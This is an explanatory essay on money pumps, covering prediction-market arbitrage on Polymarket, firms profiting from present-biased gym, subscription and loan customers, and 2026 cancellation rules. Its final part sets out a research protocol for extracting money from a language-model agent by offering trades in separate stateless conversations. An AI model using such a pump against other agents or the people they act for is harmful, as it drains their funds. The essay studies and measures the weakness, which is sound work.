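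If all outcomes start at the same price, the program can lose at most b times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes. With 51 contests, that is only about 35b. But the prices are hard to calculate, because each one depends on a sum with two quadrillion terms. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, note that keeping prices free of arbitrage while limiting the market maker's loss is #P-hard in the worst case, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle.

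The usual way to avoid this calculation is to run a separate market for each contract and ignore the links. *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock, 2012) presents a compromise, a program that prices small groups of contracts separately and then looks for violations of rules that link the groups. In the three-state example, the rule is that two presidency tickets must cost at least as much as the three state tickets minus $1. When the program finds a violation, it makes the trades an exploiter would make until the prices obey the rule. It can miss violations of rules it doesn't check, but it never has to list every outcome. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues used this method in a public market in 2012, described in *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, where users could bet on any of millions of predictions.

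Kroer and colleagues instead move the prices towards the nearest coherent set. Any coherent set of prices is a weighted average of complete outcomes, so their algorithm builds one up step by step. At each step, an integer-programming solver (software for problems with yes-or-no choices) finds the outcome that would help most, and the algorithm mixes it in. They tested this on bets about the 2010 American college basketball tournament, which had 2^63 possible outcomes. The method was practical there, even though the problem is hard in the worst case, and it made the prices more accurate.

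### What traders have taken from Polymarket

Polymarket matches buyers with sellers and leaves most inconsistencies for traders to find. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) searched the trading records of markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. It estimates that traders made about $39.6 million from inconsistent prices, of which a single account made $2.0 million.

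| Prices that didn't fit together | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Yes and No on one outcome | $10.6 million |
| Different outcomes in one market | $29.0 million |
| Outcomes in two linked markets | $95,000 |

Many of these profits were probably not guaranteed when the trader started. Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases by the same account within about an hour as one strategy, even if the trader left out unlikely outcomes. Someone who buys Yes at 45 cents and No at 50 cents half an hour later gains 5 cents, but risked a loss until the second purchase.

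Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied a stricter test. They counted a profit only if the trader bought every outcome within ten minutes, or bought a set of No contracts and exchanged it through Polymarket's conversion system within about ten seconds. They found $291,424 in profits for the same year, about 1% of the $29.0 million. The test may miss some slower sure bets, but it gives a better idea of how much traders made without risk.

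Gebele and colleagues also left out trades that combine Yes and No on the same outcome, because Polymarket treats an offer to buy Yes at 40 cents as an offer to sell No at 60 cents. In more than 308 million messages from one week, the Yes and No offers matched exactly, apart from 20 isolated errors in the data. Traders who got both contracts for less than $1 therefore probably bought them at different times.

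The amount from linked markets is small partly because the links are hard to find. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to compare 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US elections. It classified 1,576 pairs as dependent, but only 13 remained after a computer check and a manual review. Because they compared only two markets at a time, they would also have missed cases like the three-state example.

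Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, avoided the search problem by studying basketball, where the links between contracts are obvious. If one contract pays when the favourite wins and another pays unless the favourite wins by at least two points, at least one of them must pay. They recorded the offers on 173 games every few seconds and found 290 occasions when such a pair cost less than $1, nearly all of them during play. Half of the opportunities during games disappeared within 16 seconds. An exploiter who caught all 290 and spent up to $100 on each would have made $559.59, or less than $2 each time. In more than three-quarters of cases, there weren't enough contracts on offer to spend the full $100. Cheng and colleagues also found seven cases in which both sides of a single contract cost less than $1 together, but some of those could be data errors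 of the kind Gebele and colleagues describe.

### When correcting a price doesn't pay

Polymarket's conversion system provides a natural comparison between inconsistencies that traders can profit from immediately and ones that require them to wait. Suppose three candidates are running and one must win. A full set of No contracts will pay $2, because two candidates will lose. If the set costs $1.95, a trader can buy it, convert it into $2 at once and reuse the money. A full set of Yes contracts will pay $1, but Polymarket has no such conversion for it, so a trader who buys the set for 97 cents has to wait until the election is settled to collect.

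Gebele and colleagues reconstructed the offers on Polymarket for a sample of hours in April and May 2026. They found 2,098 episodes of profitable inconsistency on the side without a conversion but only 36 on the side with one. Over the whole period covered by their trading records, however, traders made about $1.09 million from conversions but only $32,000 from complete sets held until settlement. Traders probably remove inconsistencies quickly when they can reuse their money and leave them alone when the profit isn't worth the wait. An experimenter who looked only at prices might wrongly conclude that traders were much less coherent about one kind of contract.

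Competition seems to have reduced the profit from conversions too. The typical conversion earned about $1 until July 2024, 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and 8 cents by early 2026, while losses became more common. The ten most successful accounts made about three-quarters of the money.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the two kinds of inconsistency may differ in other ways. But Gebele and colleagues have built a prototype of the missing conversion, so Polymarket could test their explanation directly. If Polymarket introduced the conversion and the inconsistencies on that side disappeared, they had probably lasted because of the cost of waiting.

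## Selling to present-biased consumers

Many firms make money when customers don't carry out their plans. A gym can sell a membership to someone who intends to exercise but stays at home, and a lender can collect extra fees from someone who meant to repay on time. The firm profits because these customers' preferences change over time. Economists have used billing and attendance records to estimate how much such customers lose. But people also overpay because they forget about a subscription or find cancelling tiresome, and neither requires inconsistent preferences.

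### Planning to go and staying home

Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now. Economists usually describe it with the beta-delta model, in which a person multiplies the value of anything that will happen in t days by β × δ^t. δ is slightly below 1 and represents ordinary impatience. β applies equally to everything in the future but not to the present, so a β below 1 produces present bias. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) cites estimates of β between 0.5 and 0.8 from people's behaviour outside the laboratory.

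Suppose a gym visit takes $10 worth of effort on the day and brings $13 worth of better health later. The customer has a β of 0.7, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. A week ahead, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so she values the visit at 0.7 × (13 − 10), or $2.10, and plans to go. On the day, the effort counts in full but the benefit is worth only 0.7 × 13, or $9.10, so she stays home. She then plans to go next week, and the same thing happens.

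How much the gym can charge her depends on whether she foresees this. A naive customer believes she will have no present bias in future. She expects ten visits to bring her a net benefit of $30, so she will pay up to $30 for a ten-visit pass if the bill comes later. If she has to pay at the desk, she will pay only up to $21, because β reduces the value of the later visits but not the immediate price. She never uses the pass. A sophisticated customer knows that her β will still be 0.7 on the day, so she expects to stay home and pays nothing. She could also protect herself through resolute choice, by going to the gym as planned even though she no longer wants to.

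Many people are probably in between, aware of their present bias but inclined to underestimate it. In this example, a customer expects to go if she thinks her future β will be above 10/13, or about 0.77. A customer who expects 0.75 overestimates her β but won't buy the pass, while one who expects 0.8 will pay as much as a fully naive customer, so a small mistake can cost as much as a large one.

### Gym members who rarely went

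DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England between 1997 and 2001. Staff swiped each member's card at every visit, so the researchers could compare what people paid with how often they came. At the two more expensive clubs, a monthly contract cost $70 to $85 and renewed automatically until the member cancelled. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year. Anyone could instead buy ten visits for $100.

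Members on the monthly contract who had no employer subsidy visited an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months and paid $17.27 per visit. Eighty percent of them would have saved money by buying ten-visit passes. Those who joined early in the study lost an average of $614 over their whole membership, out of $1,423 paid.

Monthly members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. They paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond the first year. By the same calculation, annual members lost nothing on average, though there were few of them. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the automatic expiry of annual contracts limited these members' losses.

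The model can explain the delay as well as the missed visits. Suppose cancelling takes $15 worth of effort and saves $1 a day. If a naive member with a β of 0.7 cancels today, she bears the full $15. If she waits until tomorrow, she expects the same effort plus one more day's fee, which today feels like 0.7 × $16, or $11.20. So she decides to cancel tomorrow, and the next day she makes the same decision. A sophisticated member knows she may want to put it off again tomorrow. If she expects that waiting would mean paying seven more days of fees, waiting feels like 0.7 × $22, or $15.40, so she cancels today.

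DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate how long members would delay cancelling if the effort averaged $15 and varied a little from day to day. A naive member with a β of 0.7 would wait about as long as real members did, while a sophisticated one would wait less than 15 days, even with a β of 0.5. The match for naive members depends on the variation being small. If the effort varied much more, a naive member would soon reach a day when cancelling was easy, and the model would predict shorter delays than the clubs recorded.

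The researchers also considered other explanations.

| Explanation | What it can explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Members forget to cancel | Long delays | Overpaying from the start |
| Cancelling takes effort, but members have no present bias | Delays of up to about ten days | Delays of more than two months |
| Members dislike paying per visit | Choosing a flat fee | Monthly members staying longer than annual members |
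| Sophisticated members choose a flat fee so that they will go more often | Paying more per visit | Long delays |
| Sales staff put pressure on members | Choice of contract and long delays | Members' high expectations of attendance |

The evidence on expectations comes from a survey of 48 people in a shopping mall. Those who belonged to a health club expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, more than twice the average attendance in the club records. When the researchers asked all 48 to imagine going only five times a month, 30 preferred the ten-visit pass to a $70 monthly contract. This suggests that people would often choose the cheaper option if they predicted their attendance correctly. But the people surveyed weren't the members in the records, and they were answering hypothetical questions.

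Members who paid the most per visit also tended to wait longest to cancel, as we would expect if one kind of overconfidence caused both. That overconfidence need not be about self-control, since, as DellaVigna and Malmendier point out, people who overestimate how efficient they will be would make the same mistakes. The records are therefore better evidence that members misjudged their future behaviour than that present bias caused the misjudgement.

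### What happens when a card expires

Subscriptions often continue because the customer does nothing. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) studies what happens when doing nothing ends the subscription. When a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the customer usually has to give each subscription service the new details to keep the subscription. The paper uses records from a large American payment card network to follow about 635,000 subscriptions to ten services. Each customer's card was due for replacement, or had gone missing, 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

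In the two months around a card replacement, the share of original subscribers still paying fell by an average of 8 percentage points a month, compared with 2 points in other months. Grocery spending on the same account recovered completely, so people don't seem to have simply moved their spending to other cards.

This works like a control path, since it reverses which choice requires effort. If customers had kept their subscriptions only because they valued them, most would have entered the new card details. But the drop doesn't show that everyone who left had been paying for something unwanted. Suppose that cancelling or renewing takes $3 worth of effort and that customers consider only the coming month. A customer who values the service at $1 less than its price will keep it when renewal is automatic, and one who values it at $1 more than its price will let it lapse when the card changes.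 Both take the easier option, but only the first pays more than the service is worth to them.

Einav and colleagues estimated the effect on revenue using two models. In one, customers always notice their subscriptions when a card changes, but otherwise only some of the time. At the average service, a customer had an 18% chance of noticing the subscription in a given month, and inattention raised revenue by 87%. In the other model, customers always pay attention but find switching burdensome, and revenue rises by 120%. The effect of inattention varied widely between services. Full attention would have shortened the average subscription from 14.2 months to 3.9 at one service, but only from 23.8 to 20.4 at another.

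The card records can't distinguish inattention from present bias, though Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more. They cite a survey in which almost 90% of people underestimated what they spent on subscriptions. A person who forgets a subscription may have consistent preferences, and would have cancelled at once if reminded. Sellers' revenue from uncancelled subscriptions therefore doesn't measure how much money present bias costs consumers.

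These estimates also take the original subscribers as given, but people who expect to forget to cancel may never sign up. In an experiment that Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain ran with a European newspaper, fewer people accepted an offer that renewed automatically than one that ended unless they renewed it, so they seem to have foreseen at least part of the problem. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the card study, Strulov-Shlain agrees that much of sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers, but considers it unclear how harmful this is.

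### Borrowers who know they will borrow again

Payday loans, which are small loans due on the borrower's next payday, seem to exploit naive customers. According to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* (2021), a typical loan costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, and in 2011–12 more than 80% of loans led to another within 30 days. At that rate, someone who borrows $100 and renews the loan six times pays $105 in fees and still owes the $100.

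In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked with a large lender to find out whether payday borrowers expect to borrow again. The sample was 1,205 borrowers at 41 payday lending centres in Indiana, according to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*. The least experienced quarter underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, while the rest predicted this correctly on average. Allcott and colleagues had also asked 103 experts on payday lending and behavioural economics, who expected the average borrower to be far too optimistic.

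Borrowers can predict their own behaviour accurately and still be present-biased. The borrowers in this study were willing to pay a significant premium for an incentive to avoid future borrowing. Suppose a borrower can buy a $100 reward for staying out of debt, and thinks she has a 50% chance of earning it. If she only wants the money and doesn't mind risk, the reward is worth at most $50 to her. If she pays $60, she must also value its effect on her behaviour. Allcott and colleagues conclude that borrowers know they are time-inconsistent.

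Self-knowledge therefore protects borrowers less than it protects gym customers. A sophisticated customer can refuse a gym pass she won't use, but someone who needs cash may take a loan even though she expects to renew it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that banning payday loans would leave borrowers worse off than they are under existing rules. Limits on repeat borrowing might help by making people repay sooner, which is closer to what they want in the long run. The lender collects $105 in fees, but not all of that is the cost of naivety.

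Credit-card customers may underestimate how long they will borrow. In their 2004 paper *Time Inconsistency in the Credit Card Market*, the economists Haiyan Shui and Lawrence Ausubel used data from a large randomised trial of mailed card offers. More people accepted a lower introductory rate that lasted a short time than a higher one that lasted longer, even though their later borrowing showed that the longer offer would have cost them less. For example, someone who owes $2,000 for six months pays $50 in interest at an annual rate of 5% and $80 at 8%. But if she owes it for a full year, and the 5% rate rises to 16% after six months while the 8% rate stays the same, the first card costs her $210 and the second $160.

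### What competition can and can't prevent

Rival dealers could have bid away most of the profit from pumping Lichtenstein's student. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved the much more general result that no consumer in a competitive market makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. They call such a series a Dutch book, though in the terms used here it is closer to a money pump.

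The theorem covers a wide range of consumers. Their preferences must be time-separable, which roughly means that what they consume on one date doesn't affect how much they value consumption on another. Otherwise the preferences can take any form, and consumers can be completely wrong about what they will do later. The important assumption is that everyone trades at competitive prices.

Suppose apples and oranges both sell for $1, and a customer changes her mind every day about which she prefers. She swaps an apple for an orange one day and swaps it back the next. Trading at market prices protects her because each trade gives her something worth as much as what she gave up, so trading alone can't leave her with an apple and less money.

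Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, conclude that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people wrongly predict their own behaviour. Suppose a saver pays $10 to move her money into a long-term account, planning to leave it there. A month later she wants to spend it, and pays another $10 to take it out. She has lost $20, even if each fee only covers the bank's costs. If she had foreseen the withdrawal, she wouldn't have paid the first fee.

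The theorem also doesn't guarantee that people will use what they buy. A gym pass may be worth its market price on the day of purchase and nothing once it expires. Competition should push the price of passes towards the cost of serving their holders, which would be low if they seldom came, but naive customers would still buy passes they never used.

Competition may offer even less protection when a contract has several prices. *Exploiting Naïveté about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (2010), by Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi, models lenders who compete for present-biased borrowers. The loans are cheap if repaid on schedule but carry large penalties for delay. Borrowers who misjudge their self-control borrow too much, repay late and suffer large welfare losses, even though competition leaves the lenders with no excess profit.

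Customers can lose without anyone gaining. Suppose, for example, that a loan would let a customer buy something worth $3 more to her than its price, and that serving someone who repays late costs the lender $5.

| | Plain loan | Loan with a bonus and a late fee |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | $5 charge | $10 bonus at the start, $15 if late |
| Gain she expects, if she plans to repay on time | −$2 | +$13 |
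| Gain she gets, if she repays late | −$2 | −$2 |
| Lender's profit, if she repays late | $0 | $0 |

The customer would refuse the plain loan and be no worse off. She accepts the loan with the bonus and late fee because she doesn't expect to pay the fee, and she ends up losing $2. A rival can't attract her with a lower late fee, because she thinks the fee won't apply to her and would rather have the bonus. An experimenter who measured only the lender's profit would find no exploitation.

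This doesn't contradict Laibson and Yariv's theorem. The customer received credit in return for her payments, so she didn't simply trade away part of what she owned. The loss comes from taking a loan she would have refused if she had known when she would repay it.

Gym contracts have a similar structure. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that the most profitable contract to sell to overconfident customers charges less per visit than the visit costs the club, renews automatically and takes some effort to cancel. The typical contract in the Boston area had these features. Of the 97 clubs they surveyed, 87 offered a monthly contract that kept charging the member's card or bank account until the member cancelled.

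### How close this comes to a money pump

A customer who pays for a pass and never uses it ends up with what she started with, minus money. But she let the pass expire rather than trading it away, and until then it gave her an option that might have been worth something. Suppose that on two of the ten days, going to the gym takes only $8 worth of effort. Because $8 is less than $9.10, she goes on those days and gains $5 each time. A sophisticated customer would therefore pay up to $10 for the pass. A naive one expects to gain another $3 on each of the other eight days, so she would pay up to $34. If she pays $34, her naivety costs her $24, not the whole price.

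The amount a customer overpays because she mispredicts her behaviour is a better measure of exploitation than a firm's revenue, but calculating it requires an estimate of what she would have paid if she had predicted correctly. DellaVigna and Malmendier approximate it at $614 by comparing what members paid with the lowest price for the same visits. The $187 that members paid after their last visit is closer to a pure loss, although they could still have gone back.

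A gym could run a true money pump by selling places in a class and then charging for cancellation. A customer with no booking plans to go, and will pay up to $3 for a place, billed later. On the day, going feels like a loss of $0.90, so she will pay up to $0.90 to cancel. If the cancellation fee is $0.80, she pays it and again has no booking, but is up to $3.80 poorer. A sophisticated customer, who foresees this, wouldn't book on these terms. She might book if the fee were $1, because she would then rather go than pay to cancel.

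Automatic renewal counts as executed extraction, but it is a less direct test of what people will accept because the customer accepts each month's charge by doing nothing. She might want the service, plan to cancel tomorrow or have forgotten that it exists. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking a random group of subscribers each month whether they want to continue, with equally easy buttons for yes and no. Sending another group only a reminder would show how much of the effect came from attention alone.

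### Cancellation rules in late 2026

The reason people fail to cancel also affects which rules would help. With a β of 0.7, the gym member who wastes $1 a day keeps planning to cancel tomorrow if cancelling takes $15 worth of effort, but cancels immediately if it takes less than about $2.33 worth. An easy cancellation process could therefore stop her procrastinating, but it wouldn't help someone who has forgotten the subscription. That person needs a reminder or a contract that expires. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring an active choice every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue if the cause is inattention and 48% if it is switching costs, assuming that the same people sign up.

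The United States has no general federal rule that requires cancelling to be as easy as signing up. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approved one in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. That left a 1973 rule. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that this rule covers only one type of subscription plan. State laws and narrower federal laws on online sales and telemarketing still apply. The FTC restarted the rulemaking in March 2026 and took comments until April 13, but had announced no replacement by early October, according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026).

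New York City introduced its own rule on October 1, 2026. Businesses must let customers cancel by the same method they used to sign up, and must explain the price, renewal terms and cancellation deadline before asking for payment details. Fines start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for repeated violations. The city expects residents to save between $21.5 million and $162.5 million a year. The range is wide because it is hard to predict what people will cancel.

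The British government plans to go further by requiring reminders as well as easier cancellation. Its draft *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* would take effect on January 1, 2027, and apply only to new contracts. As of December 5, 2026, they still needed Parliament's approval, according to Subscription Compass's *UK subscription rules January 2027*. The wider rules also give customers a cooling-off period, but the draft guidance excludes some contracts, including utilities, telecoms and financial services.

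## Running a money pump on a language model across separate conversations

A language model in a stateless session has no memory of earlier conversations unless someone supplies a record of them. An exploiter can therefore make each offer of a money pump in a new conversation, and the model will judge it without knowing about the others. Researchers have repeatedly found the inconsistencies that such a pump would need, but their evidence comes mostly from stated choices and prices.

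### Building the pump

The experimenter first asks the model to choose between pairs of items and to name prices for them, using a new session for every question. Each pair should appear in both orders and in several wordings, since the order alone can change a model's ranking. Andrews suggests giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that its answers should agree across roles. The experimenter should ask for buying and selling prices separately, because the exploiter will sell to the model at its buying price and buy from it at its selling price.

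The experimenter then splits the answers into two random halves, looks for a cycle in one half and checks it in the other. This guards against cycles that arise by chance when many triads are searched. Ten items form 120 triads. If a model chose at random and each half held ten answers per pair, an average of about 1.2 triads would show a cycle in the first half, with the model favouring each step at least seven times out of ten. Each of those cycles would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing the same test in the second half.

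If a cycle survives, the experimenter must turn it into a set of offers to swap for a fee the model is willing to pay. The experimenter can ask the model in further sessions whether it would pay 10 cents, 50 cents or $1 for each swap, and then fix the fees before trading starts.

Suppose the P-bet offers an 80% chance of $10 and the $-bet a 25% chance of $32, so both are worth $8 on average. The model starts with $100. It would pay up to $8.80 for the $-bet, would pay 20 cents to swap the $-bet for the P-bet, and would sell the P-bet for $7.50.

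| Conversation | Offer | Model's item if it accepts | Model's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy the $-bet for $8.60 | $-bet | $91.40 |
| 2 | Swap the $-bet and $0.10 for the P-bet | P-bet | $91.30 |
| 3 | Sell the P-bet for $7.70 | none | $99.00 |

Each offer goes to the model in a new conversation. The prompt gives the model's current item and balance and makes clear that it may refuse. A program outside the model records every offer, answer and payment, and supplies the correct item and balance for the next prompt. Other accounts should receive the offers in reverse, to check whether the model accepts every offer.

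The experimenter also has to decide in advance when to stop, for example after three circuits or after the second refusal of the same offer. Otherwise, the effect of repeating offers can look like a preference cycle. A model that accepts each of three swaps 20% of the time will complete a circuit in 0.8% of attempts if it gets each offer once, but in 71% if the exploiter can make each offer up to ten times. When trading stops partway through a circuit, the ledger should also count the value of the item the model still holds.

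### What memory would change

A model with no memory between conversations loses the usual defences against a money pump. It can't look ahead to offers it doesn't know about or carry a plan from one conversation to the next. It also can't refuse items that are worse than something it has held, because it doesn't know what it has held. Refusing an offer gives little protection, because the exploiter can reword the offer and try again.

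Some defences work without memory. If the model valued each bet in the example at its average payout of $8, it would not pay $8.60 in the first conversation, however often the exploiter asked. The account owner could also include a rule in every prompt, such as never paying to exchange one bet for another, but this would stop some good trades.

To find out how much memory matters, an experimenter can randomly assign accounts to three conditions with the same offers and fees.

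| Condition | What the model sees besides the offer | Defences this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Its current item and balance | Rules that give the same answer every time |
| Ledger shown | Also its past trades and balances | Noticing the loss and refusing anything worse than it has held |
| Full history shown | Also every earlier offer, with its own answers and reasons | Keeping to a plan it wrote earlier |

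Without memory, an agent with a preference cycle might pay $3 per circuit. If it saw the ledger and refused any item worse than one it had already held, it might pay only $1 in total, and it would end up with an item it prefers to the one it started with.

If losses fall when the model sees only the ledger, it can use a bare record of its trades to protect itself. If they fall only when it sees the full history, its own earlier reasons or plans probably made the difference. The full history could also increase losses, because a transcript in which the model has accepted three offers may make it more likely to accept a fourth. A transcript of the same length about unrelated trades is a useful comparison. The ledger shouldn't describe the trades as a loop or a trick, since that hint might make the model refuse.

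Memory may help, because models broke far fewer rules of probability when they answered the same questions one after another in a single chat than in separate chats. But those models were making forecasts, and a model that can keep its forecasts consistent may still fail to detect that it is paying for something it used to own.

### Whether each conversation is a separate agent

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein distinguishes two things we might call the agent. One is the underlying model, which stays the same across conversations. The other is the agent of the context, which exists only within one conversation and may develop its own consistent preferences.

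If each conversation has its own agent, the pump in the example involves three agents. One buys a bet, another exchanges it and the third sells it, each at a price it considers good. No agent ends up with what it started with minus some money, so none has been pumped. They are in much the same position as Christensen's married couple.

If a money pump takes $1 of the $100 a customer gave the model to manage, the customer has lost that dollar, however many agents took part. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* makes the related point that someone who delegates a decision to a model also gives authority to the model's preferences. The customer can lose money even if their own preferences are consistent.

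Measuring how much a deployed system could lose therefore doesn't require deciding whether answers from separate conversations belong to one agent. The result applies to the whole arrangement, including the model, its instructions and any records it receives. Two different models could produce the same loss if, for example, one chose which bets to hold and the other set their prices. But an experimenter who wants to call the model itself irrational needs to show that it also loses when it can see the full history, or explain why the separate answers belong to one agent.

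### Choosing the P-bet and pricing the $-bet higher

In May 2026, a researcher published a preregistered test of whether four language models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) show the same preference reversals as people. The researcher asked each model to choose between a P-bet and a $-bet, and to give a selling price for each bet in its own stateless session. There were 28 such pairs, plus eight in which one bet was clearly better. With three question formats, the lowest and highest reasoning settings, and ten repetitions, the test took 25,920 calls.

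Let c be the share of choices that favour the P-bet, and let v be the probability that a randomly drawn price for the P-bet is higher than one for the $-bet, counting ties as half. The inconsistency rate is c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v. The first term covers the usual human reversal, and the second covers the opposite one.

In the researcher's example, the model chooses the P-bet 80% of the time. It prices the $-bet higher 60% of the time, the P-bet higher 30% of the time, and the two equally 10% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly, the P-bet counts as higher priced with probability v = 0.35 and the $-bet with probability 0.65. The inconsistency rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

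Some of that disagreement could come from answers that vary between sessions, so the researcher also calculated a lower bound, the difference between c and v. Here it is 0.45, because the model chose the P-bet in 80% of the choices but priced it higher in only 35% of the price comparisons. At least 45% of the pairs must therefore disagree, however the answers are paired.

| Main question format, average of four models | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
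|---|---|---|
| Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The total of 48.4% isn't informative by itself, because a model that chose by coin toss and drew both prices from the same range would score 50%. The direction of the reversals is better evidence, because that random model would produce equal numbers of both kinds, while these models produced about four times as many of the kind typical of humans. The lower bound also points to a real pattern, although ten repetitions are few enough to inflate it. The random model's lower bound would average about 16%, less than half of what the researcher found at the lowest setting.

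More reasoning seems to have done more to steady the answers than to make choices agree with prices. The total fell by 17.7 percentage points, but the lower bound fell by only 7.1. Steadier answers could even help an exploiter, who has to predict which offers the model will accept. All four models became more consistent at the highest setting, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least.

The models were rarely inconsistent when one bet was clearly better, so they weren't simply bad at comparing bets. The average visible answer was almost ten times longer at the highest setting, but length doesn't fully explain the improvement, because Gemini became more consistent while its visible answers got slightly shorter. The researcher suggests that asking for a choice may draw attention to the probabilities, while asking for a price may draw attention to the size of the prize. The models may also have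 learned the human pattern from published examples of these bets.

The researcher didn't carry out any trades and asked only for selling prices. To run a pump, an exploiter also needs to know what the model would pay for the $-bet. If models have anything like the human gap between buying and selling prices, an exploiter would earn nothing from many of these reversals.

The write-up introduces the problem with a business choosing between two sales leads, one with an 80% chance of a $300 job and the other with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. Their expected values are $240 and $280, but the write-up describes them as equal. If a model put the higher price on the second lead but advised calling the first, its pricing would be right on average and its advice would cost the business an average of $40. The experiment used different bets, so this mistake doesn't affect the results.

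### Preference cycles in stated choices

A pump that uses only swaps needs a cycle among the model's choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for one by improving an option and checking whether the model still chose it. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version, A+, to A, it should also prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

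The experiment started with 146 statements from an earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues, which had concluded that larger models have more coherent values. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each statement, and the experiment kept the 100 sets that passed checks by another model. In one set, the original statement is that a human is happy for ten minutes. In the worst version, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and in the best, happiness more intense than any they have felt before.

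The models ranked the versions with an average accuracy of 97.3% when comparing them with each other. Ajayi and colleagues then compared each of the seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, in both orders. A model passed the test for an alternative if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, models passed 59.5% of these tests. The project's website, *Incoherent Values?*, gives the example of GLM-4.5 Hybrid comparing human happiness with saving one alligator from death. The model became less likely to choose the human when the happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose to the highest level.

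| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than model size. The GPT-5.4 results support this, since the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But reasoning made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse, so the benefit may depend on the model's training.

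The failure count overstates the number of cycles. If a model chooses A over B 95% of the time and A+ over B 90% of the time, it fails, but it still prefers both to B. An exploiter needs the preference to reverse, for example from choosing A over B 70% of the time to choosing A+ over B only 30% of the time. The GLM-4.5 base model, which hadn't been trained to act as an assistant, passed only 10.1% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues scored it from its internal probabilities, so even a fall from 50.2% to 50.1% would count as a failure. A steadily rising curve fitted its results better than it fitted those of almost any other model.

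The test can also miss incoherence. A model that always chose the alligator would pass, because the rate at which it did so would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed 80.1% of the time, but its choices showed a statistically clear trend in only 58.0% of comparisons, so it passed at least 22% of them without clearly responding to the improvements. Ajayi and colleagues also report that models were less coherent about religion and personal freedom than about life and species, but some of these categories contained only one, three or four of the 100 sets.

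Other tests have had more favourable results, including the one that Song and colleagues ran on Llama models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to perform the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. These choices had consequences, unlike a hypothetical choice between a happy human and an alligator. Tasks would also be better goods for a money pump, because an experimenter can assign them and let the model trade one for another before it starts work.

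An earlier experiment tested whether models would give up a preference cycle after seeing it. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) drew 50 sets of six cards from the card game Dominion and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 which card in each possible pair they would rather have in the game. They then looked for cycles and asked each model whether it wanted to remove or keep any they found. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles and always chose to remove them, under all six versions of the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes kept them.

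Some participants in economists' experiments revised their prices after losing money. A language model's promise to revise a preference may have no effect in a new conversation, which uses the same model but doesn't include the promise. Lucassen and colleagues measured only the stated decision to remove a cycle. To test whether that decision changes later choices, an experimenter would need to repeat the card choices afterwards, with and without a note of the decision.

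### The missing trades

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper addressed money pumps on language models in a 2025 conference paper, *Dutch books and money pumps*. According to Andrews, they observed that an exploiter can build Dutch books from a model's incoherent probabilities and money pumps from its intransitive preferences. They proposed correcting the model's outputs without retraining it. Andrews doesn't say whether they offered the trades to a model or calculated the losses from its answers, so their result doesn't establish how much a model would lose when it is free to refuse.

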